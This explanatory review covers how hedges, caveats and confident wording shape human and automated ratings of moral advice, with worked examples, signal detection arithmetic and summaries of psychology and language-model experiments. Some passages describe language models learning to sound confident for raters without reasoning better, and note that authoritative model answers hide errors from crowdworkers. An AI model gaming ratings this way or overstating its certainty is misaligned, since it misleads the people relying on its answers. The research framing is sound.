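# How confident wording and hedging affect ratings of moral reasoning

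## What hedges and caveats are, and what a rating of moral reasoning measures

People who grade moral advice respond to how certain it sounds as well as to what it argues. This matters because large language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to write answers) now give moral advice, and developers use grades to shape them. A rater reads two answers and records which one is better, and that record is called a preference label. Developers train a reward model on many such labels so that it can score new answers, and its scores then guide the training of another model. Sometimes a language model, called an automated judge, grades or compares the answers in place of a person. If graders favor confident wording or caveats, models will learn to produce them, even if their moral reasoning does not improve.

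### Four answers to one dilemma

Suppose a woman hears from a colleague that her close friend's husband is having an affair. She asks whether she should tell the friend. Here are four short answers.

- Assertive: "Clearly, you should tell her. She is obviously making plans on a false belief about her marriage, and keeping quiet definitely makes you part of the deception."
- Hedged: "Perhaps you should tell her. She is possibly making plans on a false belief about her marriage, and keeping quiet perhaps makes you part of the deception."
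- Caveated: "You should tell her. She is making plans on a false belief about her marriage, and keeping quiet makes you part of the deception. The exception is if she has told you that she would rather not know, because then the choice is hers and you would be overriding it."
- Withheld verdict: "People see this differently. Some put honesty between friends first, and others think a marriage is nobody else's business. Only you can decide what is right here."

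In ordinary speech, people call all of the last three "hedging", though they do different things. Assertive wording presents a claim as certain, often with boosters such as "clearly" or "without doubt". A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "might", "perhaps" or "I think", that lowers the stated certainty of a claim. The hedged answer above gives the same advice and reasons as the assertive one, and differs from it in three words.

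A caveat is a statement that limits a conclusion by naming a condition, an exception or an opposing consideration. The caveated answer adds a claim and a reason, both of which a reader could dispute, but it contains no hedge. An answer that withholds a verdict discusses a moral question without stating what is right or what to do. The woman doesn't get what she asked for, even though the wording is firm ("only you can decide" leaves little room for doubt). Real answers mix these features, and a long answer from a model may contain all of them.

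### What raters actually answer

Perceived reasoning quality is how good a rater judges the reasoning to be, which can differ from how good it is by an independent check. Researchers often study it indirectly, by asking raters related questions about agreement, trust, usefulness, thoughtfulness or whether the reasoning contains an error.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people three of these questions. Each person read one model-written explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short scenario. The error question was about the explanation ("Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?"), the agreement question was about the verdict ("How much do you agree with the model's final judgment?"), and the trust question was about the system ("Would you trust the system to make similar judgments?").

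A reader can disagree with an answer, or distrust it, without finding a fault in its reasoning. Someone who believes that other people's marriages are private will disagree with the assertive, hedged and caveated answers alike, however well argued they are, but may find no error in any of them. Trust depends on the source. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of research on advice-taking, traces trust in an adviser to perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, none of which is a property of an argument. Some people already have a low opinion of the source and might not trust even a flawless paragraph from it. Participants in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* rated their willingness to consider asking a chatbot for moral advice at 2.38 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

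A rating of thoughtfulness measures how much care the writer seems to have taken. A "perhaps" can make the writer seem careful even when the argument is poor. The response that withholds a verdict might score well on thoughtfulness but badly on usefulness, because it brings the woman no closer to an answer.

Results also depend on whether people rate answers or choose between them. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, found no significant difference between the usefulness ratings of a model's ethical advice and those of a newspaper ethicist's, yet 57% of participants preferred the model's when they chose directly. In a direct choice, even a slight preference counts as a full vote, and the same is true of a preference label.

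In Park and colleagues' data, agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Both were negatively correlated with error reports, at −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust. These negative correlations call for caution because every participant answered the error question first, and someone who has just reported an error has good reason to rate the system lower. The trust ratings of participants who missed an error the researchers had planted are more informative. They averaged 3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.23 for explanations with no planted error, so an unnoticed error barely lowered trust.

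### The tone effect, and what gets mixed up with it

The tone effect is the change in a rating when only the expressed certainty of a text changes and its content stays the same. As a difference of mean ratings,

$$T = \bar{r}_{\text{assertive}} - \bar{r}_{\text{hedged}}$$

If readers rated the reasoning at an average of 5.1 out of 7 in the assertive answer above and 4.7 in the hedged answer, the tone effect would be +0.4. A positive value means that assertive wording raised the rating. When the outcome is error reports, a positive value means that assertive wording led to more reports, which is a worse result for the text.

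An experiment that compares only a version with boosters and a version with hedges cannot show whether the boosters helped or the hedges hurt. It also needs a version with neither, and experimenters do not always define that version the same way. Park and colleagues included a neutral wording, but its typical markers were "likely" and "suggests", which are mild hedges by the definition used here.

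Changing how a claim is hedged can also change its content. The claim that silence *definitely* makes the woman part of a deception is stronger than the claim that it *perhaps* does, and easier to refute, so a careful reader could fault the first but not the second. An effect of tone on ratings is therefore a bias only when the rating changes out of proportion to the strength of the claim, or in the wrong direction.

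Most of the trouble, though, comes from comparisons that change more than tone. The caveated answer is 50 words long and the hedged one 27. If raters prefer the caveated answer, they may be rewarding the exception, the reason given for it, the length, or an impression of modesty, and the preference label alone doesn't show which. Park and colleagues swapped individual words and checked that the edits had not changed length, which is about as well controlled as such a manipulation can be.

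Refusals are a worse problem, because a withheld verdict can be classified with a hedged one. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave models 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. When the models answered in free prose, a second model classified each answer by how it assigned blame. On a validation sample, this second model labeled 40% of answers "no verdict", compared with 15–19% for human annotators. The researchers think it probably treated hedged or advice-like answers as abstentions. An analysis using such labels could report that raters dislike hedging when they actually dislike getting no answer.

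### Fewer error reports can mean two things

Error detection measures whether a reader reports a flaw in a text that contains one. On its own it is ambiguous, though it looks like the most objective of these measures. Park and colleagues found fewer error reports when the wording was confident, which could have two causes. Readers may have become worse at telling flawed texts from sound ones (a loss of sensitivity), or less willing to report an error in any text, flawed or sound (a higher response threshold).

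Signal detection theory keeps these apart, and *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) sets out its vocabulary. When a reader reports an error in a flawed text, that is a hit; silence about the same text is a miss. An error report on a sound text is a false alarm. With $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false-alarm rate, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity ($d'$) and threshold ($c$):

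$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a positive $c$ means the reader is reluctant to report errors. The counts below are invented.

| Wording | Errors reported in 100 flawed texts | Errors reported in 100 sound texts | $d'$ | $c$ |
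|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 69 | 31 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Assertive, case 1 | 50 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Assertive, case 2 | 50 | 31 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In both assertive cases the reader catches 50 flaws, compared with 69 under hedged wording, so an experimenter who used only flawed texts could not tell the two cases apart. In case 1 she also makes about half as many false accusations as under hedged wording, and her discrimination has not changed. She sorts 134 of the 200 texts correctly, compared with 138 under hedged wording. In case 2 assertive wording has reduced her discrimination, and she sorts only 119 correctly.

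False alarms are common enough to matter. Participants in Park and colleagues' experiment reported an error in 15.5% of the explanations that the researchers had verified as sound.

A higher threshold can be good. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to people who take advice from an AI system, and treats their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice as separate from their general tendency to accept it. When the system is more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice improves the results. That argument requires knowing how often the person and the system are each right.

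### Why moral questions differ from factual ones

For factual questions, one can check whether hedged answers are wrong more often. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared models' answers with known correct ones and found that hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so hedging was a weak sign of error. Nobody can compute the same percentages for advice about the affair because, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva put it, correctness is "undefined" in normative judgment.

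Asking experts does not remove the difficulty, because medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and even whole ethical frameworks. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program needed one definite response per case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

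Part of the reasoning can still be checked. A reader can find a contradiction, an invented fact or a missing premise without knowing whether the friend ought to hear the news. Park and colleagues planted these kinds of error. Checking for them is an independent test of moral reasoning, but a narrow one, because an argument can pass it and still weigh loyalty against privacy very badly.

A hedge can express factual or moral uncertainty. Suppose a woman has only a colleague's word that her friend's husband is having an affair. Better evidence could remove her factual uncertainty about the affair, but it would not settle the moral question of whether friendship obliges her to speak. "Perhaps you should tell her" could express either kind of uncertainty, and a caveat usually shows which one the writer means.

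Philosophers sometimes treat moral uncertainty as a spread of credence over rival moral theories. *MET* (2026), a method for guiding language models through moral questions, lists this among several options, which can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an adviser is asked whether a woman should tell her friend something. The adviser gives 60% credence to a theory on which telling is better than silence by 10 units, and 40% to one on which telling is worse by 30. If the adviser follows the more probable theory, the woman should tell. If the adviser goes by expected value, she should keep quiet, because the expected value of telling is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 30 = -6$. This calculation assumes that the two theories share a unit of value, which is contentious. An adviser in this position who wrote "clearly, you should tell her" would be misreporting how uncertain the answer is.

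A hedge may be the correct response, and sometimes withholding a verdict may be too. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compared people and models on moral dilemmas, treats indecision as a possible sign of unresolved conflict or of a need for more deliberation. It found indecision much less often in models than in people. A rater who penalizes or rewards every hedge is therefore making a mistake.

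### Measuring how certain a text sounds

Readers can judge a model's confidence only from its wording. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) call how confident the wording sounds linguistic assertiveness, and separate it from internal certainty, the probability a model attaches to its own answer. In their survey, internal certainty correlated at only 0.15 with how assertive people found the text. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets and found that the confidence behind a given phrase varied from one task to another. A hedge such as "perhaps" therefore makes an answer sound less certain to readers without reliably indicating the model's internal certainty.

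Researchers can measure how assertive a text sounds directly, by asking readers to rate it. Ghafouri and colleagues had coders score 800 texts from 0 (hesitant, uncertain or non-committal) to 10 (no room for doubt), and individual coders' scores correlated with the average at about 0.7. They then trained a model to predict such scores and tested it on 1,868 ratings from 467 Americans. The model's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.59 overall, but at only 0.05 among texts rewritten to sound less assertive. The model can distinguish hedged texts from assertive ones, but it is nearly useless for measuring the degree of hedging among hedged texts.

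Counting words takes less work. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva subtract the number of uncertainty markers ("seems", "perhaps") from the number of confidence markers ("clearly", "definitely") and express the difference per 100 words. The assertive answer about the affair scores +11.1 by this formula, and the hedged one scores −11.1. The caveated answer and the withheld verdict both score zero.

A hedge lexicon assigns a level of perceived confidence to each hedging phrase. Earlier work used a list of 18 phrases. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 0 to 100 for 10,000 hedged expressions, with five raters for each. They then discarded ratings far from the mean for their confidence level, leaving 12,762 of the 50,000. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but some must have come from people who interpret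 words like "probably" differently.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, preserve that disagreement. Their lexicon gives each phrase a Beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the typical perceived confidence, and a larger sum $\alpha+\beta$ means closer agreement. Phrases with Beta(3, 2) and Beta(30, 20) would both average 0.6, but scores would typically differ from that average by about 0.2 for the first and 0.07 for the second. Three language models, used in place of human readers, produced the scores. These scores correlate well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.85), although the models' instructions included sample human ratings from the same source as the test.

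None of these tools settles how to score a withheld verdict. Tao and colleagues told raters to give refusals 0. Yeh and colleagues told their models to score an abstention near 0 in general, but near 100 if it firmly points to missing information. Counting hedges and boosters can also go wrong in moral prose. Yeh and colleagues built their lexicon from template sentences about things like rain, restaurants and medication, none of which states that anyone ought to do anything. In moral advice, "you may tell her" usually grants permission, and "you must tell her" states a duty. A program that counts "may" as a hedge and "must" as a booster would misclassify both.

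## Experiments with human speakers and advisers

Psychologists studied confident and hesitant speakers for decades before people began asking language models for advice, and they have two competing accounts of how listeners respond. One, called the confidence heuristic, is that listeners take confidence as a sign of knowledge because they usually can't check what the speaker knows. The other is that admitting uncertainty makes a speaker seem honest, careful or open-minded, so listeners can rate a hesitant speaker higher than a confident one. Experiments support both accounts, but most of them are about stocks, car accidents, restaurants and barbecue grills, so the results apply to moral advice only if they depend on features that moral advice shares.

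### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the stocks he gave a 70% chance rose about 70% of the time. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities than his results justified. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and his confidence led them to think he knew more.

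Judging speakers by their confidence is reasonable if people who know more also tend to sound surer. Confidence is then evidence, and a listener with nothing else to go on should use it. In MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney's (2008) explanation, people assume that confident speakers are more likely to be right until they learn something about the particular speaker.

Some experiments have found large effects. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, recruited 444 people online to play a quiz for a chance at $50, with a partner whose score would count as much as their own. Each participant compared two candidates for partner, and half of the participants did so from written statements. The confident candidate wrote that he had done better than "the vast majority of people" in a practice round, while the cautious one wrote that he was not confident and had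 "probably scored below average". On a 1-to-6 scale, participants rated the confident candidate 4.39 as a partner and the cautious one 3.19, and 68% chose the confident one. The gap in ratings was 0.90 standard deviations (d = 0.90).

That number does not isolate the effect of tone. "I probably scored below average" is hedged, but it is also evidence that the candidate did poorly, so anyone who wanted to win $50 should have preferred the other man regardless of tone. The comparison of stock advisers has a milder version of the same problem, because a forecast of 95% is a different claim from a forecast of 70%.

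Restaurant reviews come closer to a fair test, because the reviewer can recommend the same restaurant with more or less certainty. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010), in *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, used such a review to argue that the confidence heuristic holds only for amateurs. Amateurs were more persuasive when they sounded certain, but experts were more persuasive when they sounded uncertain. Karmarkar and Tormala suggested that people are surprised when an expert expresses doubt, and that surprise makes them pay attention to the message. For some years this was among the best evidence that a respected adviser gains from admitting doubt.

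A later team repeated the key experiment with 1,018 participants and did not reproduce the original result. The replication was a Registered Report, a format in which a journal accepts the plan before anyone collects data. Certainty helped the experts (d = 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.52) but made no clear difference for the amateurs (d = 0.10, interval from −0.10 to 0.34). If anything, this pattern was the opposite of the original one. Across both kinds of reviewer, the effect was d = 0.18. It was 0.25 in the team's extended analysis, which controlled for the reason the reviewer gave for being certain or uncertain.

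An effect of 0.18 is small. If you picked one reader of the certain review and one reader of the uncertain review at random, the first would be more persuaded about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For a stranger's recommendation, 0.18 is a better estimate than 0.90 of the effect of confident wording alone.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Most of this evidence compares confident speakers with unsure ones. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) suspected that researchers had conflated an adviser's self-doubt with uncertainty in the advice itself. An adviser who says "I'm not sure, but I think the home team will win" is expressing self-doubt. "The home team has a 70% chance of winning" is uncertain advice that a very confident person could give.

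In 11 studies, 4,806 participants forecast an uncertain event after getting advice about it. In most of the studies they then rated the quality of the advice, and in two they chose between advisers. Advisers who said they were "not sure" did worse than confident ones, as the confidence heuristic predicts. But participants did not penalize advisers for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. Chicago Booth's summary of the studies, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, reports that participants rated uncertain advice the same as certain advice or higher, and that when they had to choose, most chose the adviser who included the uncertainty.

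The one exception was that participants disliked it when an adviser who otherwise seemed confident qualified the advice with "probably". The word lowers the certainty of a claim without indicating by how much or why, whereas a range or a percentage gives at least some information. This matters for moral advice, which can be hedged in the same way as "probably", as in the affair example ("perhaps you should tell her").

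Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested advice that came with a confidence interval, such as a predicted score with a margin on either side. They measured whether participants used the adviser's forecast or kept their own. In all but one of the studies, participants were more likely to take the advice when it included an interval, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

The results fit together fairly well if what people dislike is an adviser who seems incompetent. Nobody knows next month's stock price, so a forecaster who gives a range shows that he understands the problem, and one who gives an exact figure may look naive. In a conference talk, Rude (2023) similarly suggested that the conflicting findings might be reconciled by asking what kind of uncertainty listeners think they are dealing with. Psychologists commonly separate uncertainty about chance events, which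 no expert could remove, from uncertainty due to missing knowledge, which an expert should already have removed.

Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones. This effect disappeared when cues suggested that the situation was close to certain. They also found that an adviser who makes several predictions can look more expert by being more confident about some than others, even if this lowers the adviser's average confidence. Their examples were financial advice, product performance and sports.

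Moral questions don't fit clearly into either kind of uncertainty. How the friend will react to news of the affair is partly a matter of chance, so saying "she may well be angry with you for a while" should not lower an adviser's ratings. Whether friendship obliges anyone to tell her is not a matter of chance. Readers who think that enough careful thought would answer that question may take an adviser's doubt as a sign of too little thought, while readers who think the question is truly difficult may admire the same doubt. The forecasting studies can't show which kind of reader is more common.

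### Which hedge, and where it falls

Early researchers treated hedges as one symptom of "powerless" speech, along with "uh" and "you know", a style the anthropologist William O'Barr had noticed among ordinary witnesses in court. Experimenters often put all of these into the same script, so when listeners found the speaker less credible, nobody could tell whether the hedges were the cause. Oba and Berger note in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion* that among the few experiments on hedges alone, some found that hedges weaken a message and others found no effect. They attribute the difference to researchers mixing strong hedges with weak ones, for example by putting "probably" and "possibly" into the same text.

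In two experiments with 111 people each, participants chose between two articles about vacation destinations. They saw a comment recommending one of the articles, supposedly from an earlier participant. That article took longer to read for the same pay, so following the recommendation meant giving up a little time.

| Comment | Chose the recommended article |
|---|---|
| Experiment on strength | |
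| "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
| Experiment on perspective | |
| "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

"I guess" was very damaging, while "I believe" did no detectable harm. But with about 37 people per wording, a true difference of 20 percentage points in either direction could easily have produced two identical figures, so the experiment doesn't establish that "I believe" is harmless. The difference between "looks to me like" and "looks like" was also not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10).

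A larger experiment with 400 people supports both patterns. Participants read a comment about a product they might buy, then rated how good the product seemed and how likely they were to buy it, on scales from 1 to 7. Comments with stronger hedges ("arguably", "I'd argue") averaged 4.91, and those with weaker ones ("it feels like", "it feels to me like") averaged 4.25. Comments whose hedges included a first-person pronoun averaged 4.86, and the others averaged 4.38. The gaps are roughly 0.6 and 0.4 standard deviations, both larger than the effect in the restaurant replication, although this experiment compared hedged comments only with each other.

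Oba and Berger argue that someone willing to present a claim as their own sounds more confident about it, even though the pronoun in "I'd argue" reduces the claim to one person's opinion. Ratings of the speaker's confidence followed the same pattern as ratings of the product, and once the researchers adjusted for perceived confidence, neither the strength of the hedge nor the pronoun had any remaining effect. The finding that some hedges are harmless is therefore evidence that some hedges don't sound doubtful, not that doubt seems honest, as the second account holds.

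The first-person pronoun seems to have a different effect in claims of full certainty. *“I am certain” is less credible than “It is certain”* (2024) reports that the impersonal version is more believable. Perhaps "I am certain" reminds listeners that a person can feel certain and still be wrong, whereas "I think" at least shows that somebody stands behind the claim. Whatever the explanation, counting first-person pronouns won't predict how people receive an answer.

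The position of the hedge can matter too. *The Effects of Hedges in Persuasive Arguments* (Durik, Britt and colleagues, 2008) varied whether a written argument hedged its data or its interpretation of the data. The harm came from casual hedges on the data. This makes sense, because readers need firm facts to reason from, while caution about what the facts mean is normal in careful writing. In the affair example, "your colleague possibly said he was having an affair" would be odd and would make a reader wonder whether the adviser had understood the question, whereas "This probably means that you should tell her" hedges only the inference.

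### After the speaker turns out to be wrong

The confidence heuristic works on people who know nothing about the speaker's record. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested what happens when people learn about the speaker's past errors. Participants read the testimony of two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, participants at first believed the confident witness more, but after learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident witness more credible.

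Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable. Suppose that 80% of witnesses are careful, and are right 95% of the time when they say they are certain. The other 20% are blusterers, who are right only 60% of the time when they say so. A certain statement from an unknown witness is then right with probability $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.88$. Now she turns out to be wrong about a detail of which she was certain. Careful witnesses make that mistake 5% of the time and blusterers 40% of the time, so

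$$P(\text{blusterer} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.67$$

The next statement she makes with certainty has a probability of only about 0.72 of being right. A second witness made the same mistake but had said she was unsure of that detail. If careful people and blusterers are wrong equally often when they admit to being unsure, the second witness's mistake doesn't show which she is, and the statements she makes with certainty still have a 0.88 probability of being right.

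Some listeners judge calibration, the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often she is right. MacCoun and colleagues had participants choose between two opposing witnesses and concluded that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom the participants believed.

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues tested the same idea in the second half of the quiz experiment. They told participants that both candidates had scored below average and asked for new ratings. The confident writer's rating fell from 4.39 to 2.80. The cautious writer's rating stayed at 3.19, since his description of himself had proved accurate, and 60% of participants now chose him. A repetition with 201 people and a different task produced the same reversal.

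The other half of the participants judged the candidates from nonverbal cues rather than statements. They watched short videos in which both men talked about topics such as where they were from, but one sprawled and spoke firmly while the other hunched and mumbled. The confident man still led after the bad news, at 2.82 to 2.45, and 67% still chose him. He had never claimed to be good at the quiz, so nobody could accuse him of a false claim. Tenney and colleagues (2019) call this plausible deniability. In further experiments, they found that confident posture did become a liability once it was clearly tied to a claim that could turn out false.

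The risk of expressing confidence depends on whether facts can contradict the speaker, rather than on whether the confidence is expressed in writing or through posture. "Clearly, you should tell her" is a written statement, but no score will show that the advice was below average. In this respect, assertive moral advice is closer to a sprawling posture than to a boast that a score could disprove.

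Weak reasons can still discredit a moral adviser. In one experiment, listeners lost trust in a confident speaker when they learned that her evidence had been weak, even though her claim turned out to be right. Careful readers of moral advice can make a similar check from the text alone. For example, they can notice when an adviser writes "obviously" before a claim about something the adviser can't know, such as what a husband intends.

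### Admitting the other side has a point

A caveat conveys something about the question as well as how sure the speaker is. The closest research is on two-sided messages, which mention the opposing case as well as their own. In *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, O'Keefe (1999) pooled the experiments that compared them with one-sided messages. Outside advertising, two-sided messages were slightly more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the opposing arguments, and slightly less persuasive if they left them unanswered.

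The caveated answer about the affair falls between the two. It accepts the friend's right not to know, rather than refuting it, and concludes that you shouldn't tell her if she has asked not to be told. Because the reader gets a reply to the objection, the answer probably has more in common with the messages that did well. An adviser who wrote "you should tell her, although some people think that marriages are private" and moved on would leave the objection unanswered, so it could still weaken the advice.

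The withheld verdict does worst by this standard because it presents both sides without rebutting either. It also lacks a conclusion, and *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness In Advertising* (2010) cites several meta-analyses in which messages that stated their conclusion persuaded more than messages that left readers to draw it. Advertisements were an exception, presumably because everyone knows the conclusion is "buy this", whereas nobody could guess what an adviser who withholds a verdict would have recommended.

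Besides persuading readers who disagree, a writer may want to seem receptive, meaning willing to engage with their views. In *Conversational Receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) collected written replies to people with opposing political views and had others rate how receptive the replies seemed. They then built a program that predicted these ratings from the wording. Hedges were among the features that made a reply seem receptive, along with acknowledging what the other person had said, stressing points of agreement, and avoiding flat negation. People on the other side thought better of those who wrote this way, and writers could learn the style from brief instructions.

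This is the best support among these studies for the idea that hedging makes someone seem open-minded, but it doesn't isolate the effect of hedging. A reply that says "I see why that worries you, and I think we both want the police to be fair" contains one "I think" but is also very courteous, and the courtesy may explain most of the effect. The setting also matters, because these replies were to someone who had already stated an opposing view, whereas a person who asks for advice often hasn't taken a side.

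### Quick decisions and moral character

Listeners wonder what a hesitant forecaster knows, but when someone hesitates over a moral choice, they also wonder about his character.

In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2013) asked participants to judge two men who each came across a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly whether to keep it, and the other decided only after long deliberation. Participants judged the quick man more harshly when both men kept the money and gave him more credit when both returned it. They took his speed as a sign that he was certain, and his certainty as a sign that his motives were unmixed.

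Certainty made the judgment of a person more extreme in whichever direction it was already going. Neither of the simple accounts predicts this, since one holds that certainty makes a person look better across the board and the other that doubt does.

This result may not apply to advice, because both men were deciding what to do themselves. An adviser who hesitates over what someone else should do with a wallet isn't showing that he would like to keep the money. The wallet case also has an obvious right answer. In a real dilemma, hesitation may suggest that the person sees what is at stake on both sides, and a quick answer may look callous. Neither man said he was unsure, so the experiment tests doubt only through the time they took to decide. The forecasters, witnesses and reviewers in the other experiments voiced doubts, but not about right and wrong.

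### A stranger's written moral advice

People who read a stranger's moral advice typically know nothing about the writer's record or qualifications and have only the text to judge by.

Expertise is the hardest condition to apply to moral advice. In one of Oba and Berger's experiments, 527 people imagined hearing that a used car was in good shape. When the speaker was a trusted mechanic, "almost certainly" was more persuasive than "it feels like" (4.88 against 4.53 out of 7). When the speaker knew little about cars, the wording made no difference (3.64 against 3.68). Expertise mattered much more than wording, since even the hesitant mechanic was more persuasive than the confident non-expert. Confidence can still help a stranger, as it did the stock advisers, because students used it to decide who was the expert. Readers of moral advice may do the same, particularly as they have no equivalent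 of a mechanic's certificate to check. If they instead treat a stranger like the speaker who knew little about cars, tone should hardly matter to them. The most reasonable expectation seems to be a small advantage for confident wording, nearer to the replication's 0.18 than to the quiz's 0.90.

Preference raters mostly can't penalize confident errors, because they never learn whether the woman told her friend or what happened as a result. Learning the outcome was the main check on overconfidence in the human experiments. Without it, raters can penalize only the flaws they find in the text.

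The differences between hedges should carry over best, because they depend only on how a reader responds to a sentence. "I think you should tell her" should be rated only slightly lower than "you should tell her", if at all, while "I guess you should tell her" should be rated much lower. But nearly all of these experiments measured whether people followed a recommendation or liked the person who made it, and a weak hedge may reduce perceived reasoning quality less than it reduces persuasion.

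Prior agreement could matter most, and an average can hide its effect. Suppose moral certainty affects readers of advice as it affected judges of the two men with the wallets, so that assertive wording raises the rating by half a point among readers who already accept the verdict and lowers it by half a point among those who reject it. If 70% of readers accept the verdict, the average effect of tone is $0.7 \times 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = +0.2$. If readers are evenly split, the average effect is zero, even though the wording changed every reader's rating. In that case, an experimenter who didn't ask participants beforehand for their own view of the case would report that tone made no difference.

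## Experiments that change the tone of model answers to factual questions

The claim that raters overlook errors in assertive text from language models comes largely from *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Raters in that experiment judged factual writing, such as instructions for making gin, and no moral arguments. But factual writing has an advantage over the advice in the experiments with human speakers, because researchers can check which answers contain errors and compare the result with what raters reported.

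### Cautious and authoritative answers to the same requests

Hosking and colleagues studied what influences people when they give a model's answer a single quality score. They used answers from five models, including Meta's Llama 2 and two versions of Cohere's Command. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere. The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions from Amazon specifications, and answered how-to questions.

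Some requests to the model included an extra instruction that the raters never saw. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if the model didn't know the topic. Another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic very well. Two more were to use simple language and to use complex language. Baseline requests had no extra instruction.

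The researchers collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 answers from paid online crowdworkers. One group scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked whether it contained particular kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive and how complex it was. The researchers asked the error checkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers.

A model that plays the role of an expert may also make more mistakes, so the researchers estimated the true error rates by checking 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

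### Fewer errors but more reports

These are the results for factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers reported an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about half as many errors in authoritative answers as in baseline answers, although the researchers found slightly more errors in the authoritative ones. At these rates, 246 of every 1,000 authoritative answers would contain an error, and crowdworkers would flag 22. Even if every flag were correct, they would miss 91% of the flawed answers, compared with at least 79% at baseline.

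The researchers found the fewest errors in the cautious answers, but crowdworkers reported the most errors in them. The same reversal appeared, more weakly, for answers that misstated something in the request. Crowdworkers reported this in 8.5% of cautious answers and 5.0% of baseline ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 15.2%.

The extra reports could mean that crowdworkers were better at detecting errors or that they were more willing to report them. The published rates fit both explanations. At those rates, 125 of every 1,000 cautious answers would contain an error, and crowdworkers would flag 71 answers. All 71 could be flawed if the crowdworkers were very alert, but only about 9 would be if they were objecting at random.

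Another test by Hosking and colleagues suggests that people's threshold for reporting errors matters. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. This didn't make the facts in the answer any less true, and the researchers had told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression of an answer and then judge its errors to match. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores, so a poor impression could also explain the extra errors that crowdworkers reported in them.

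It is fairly clear that crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers, but much less clear that those answers actually contained fewer errors. The crowdworkers' figures come from about 300 answers per instruction, before exclusions. The researchers' own figures come from far fewer, and their percentages match 12 flawed answers out of 59 at baseline, 6 out of 48 for the cautious instruction, and 14 out of 57 for the authoritative one. If baseline and cautious answers had the same true error rate, a gap as large as the one the researchers found would still occur more than a quarter of the time.

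The crowd's figures also understate how often individual crowdworkers spotted errors, because the researchers took the most common of several judgments of each answer. An error that one crowdworker in four spotted therefore counted as missed.

### Assertiveness and quality scores

Across all the answers, ratings of assertiveness correlated strongly with quality scores, at 0.68. Sounding sure may raise an answer's score, but Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run the other way, because people may perceive good answers as more assertive.

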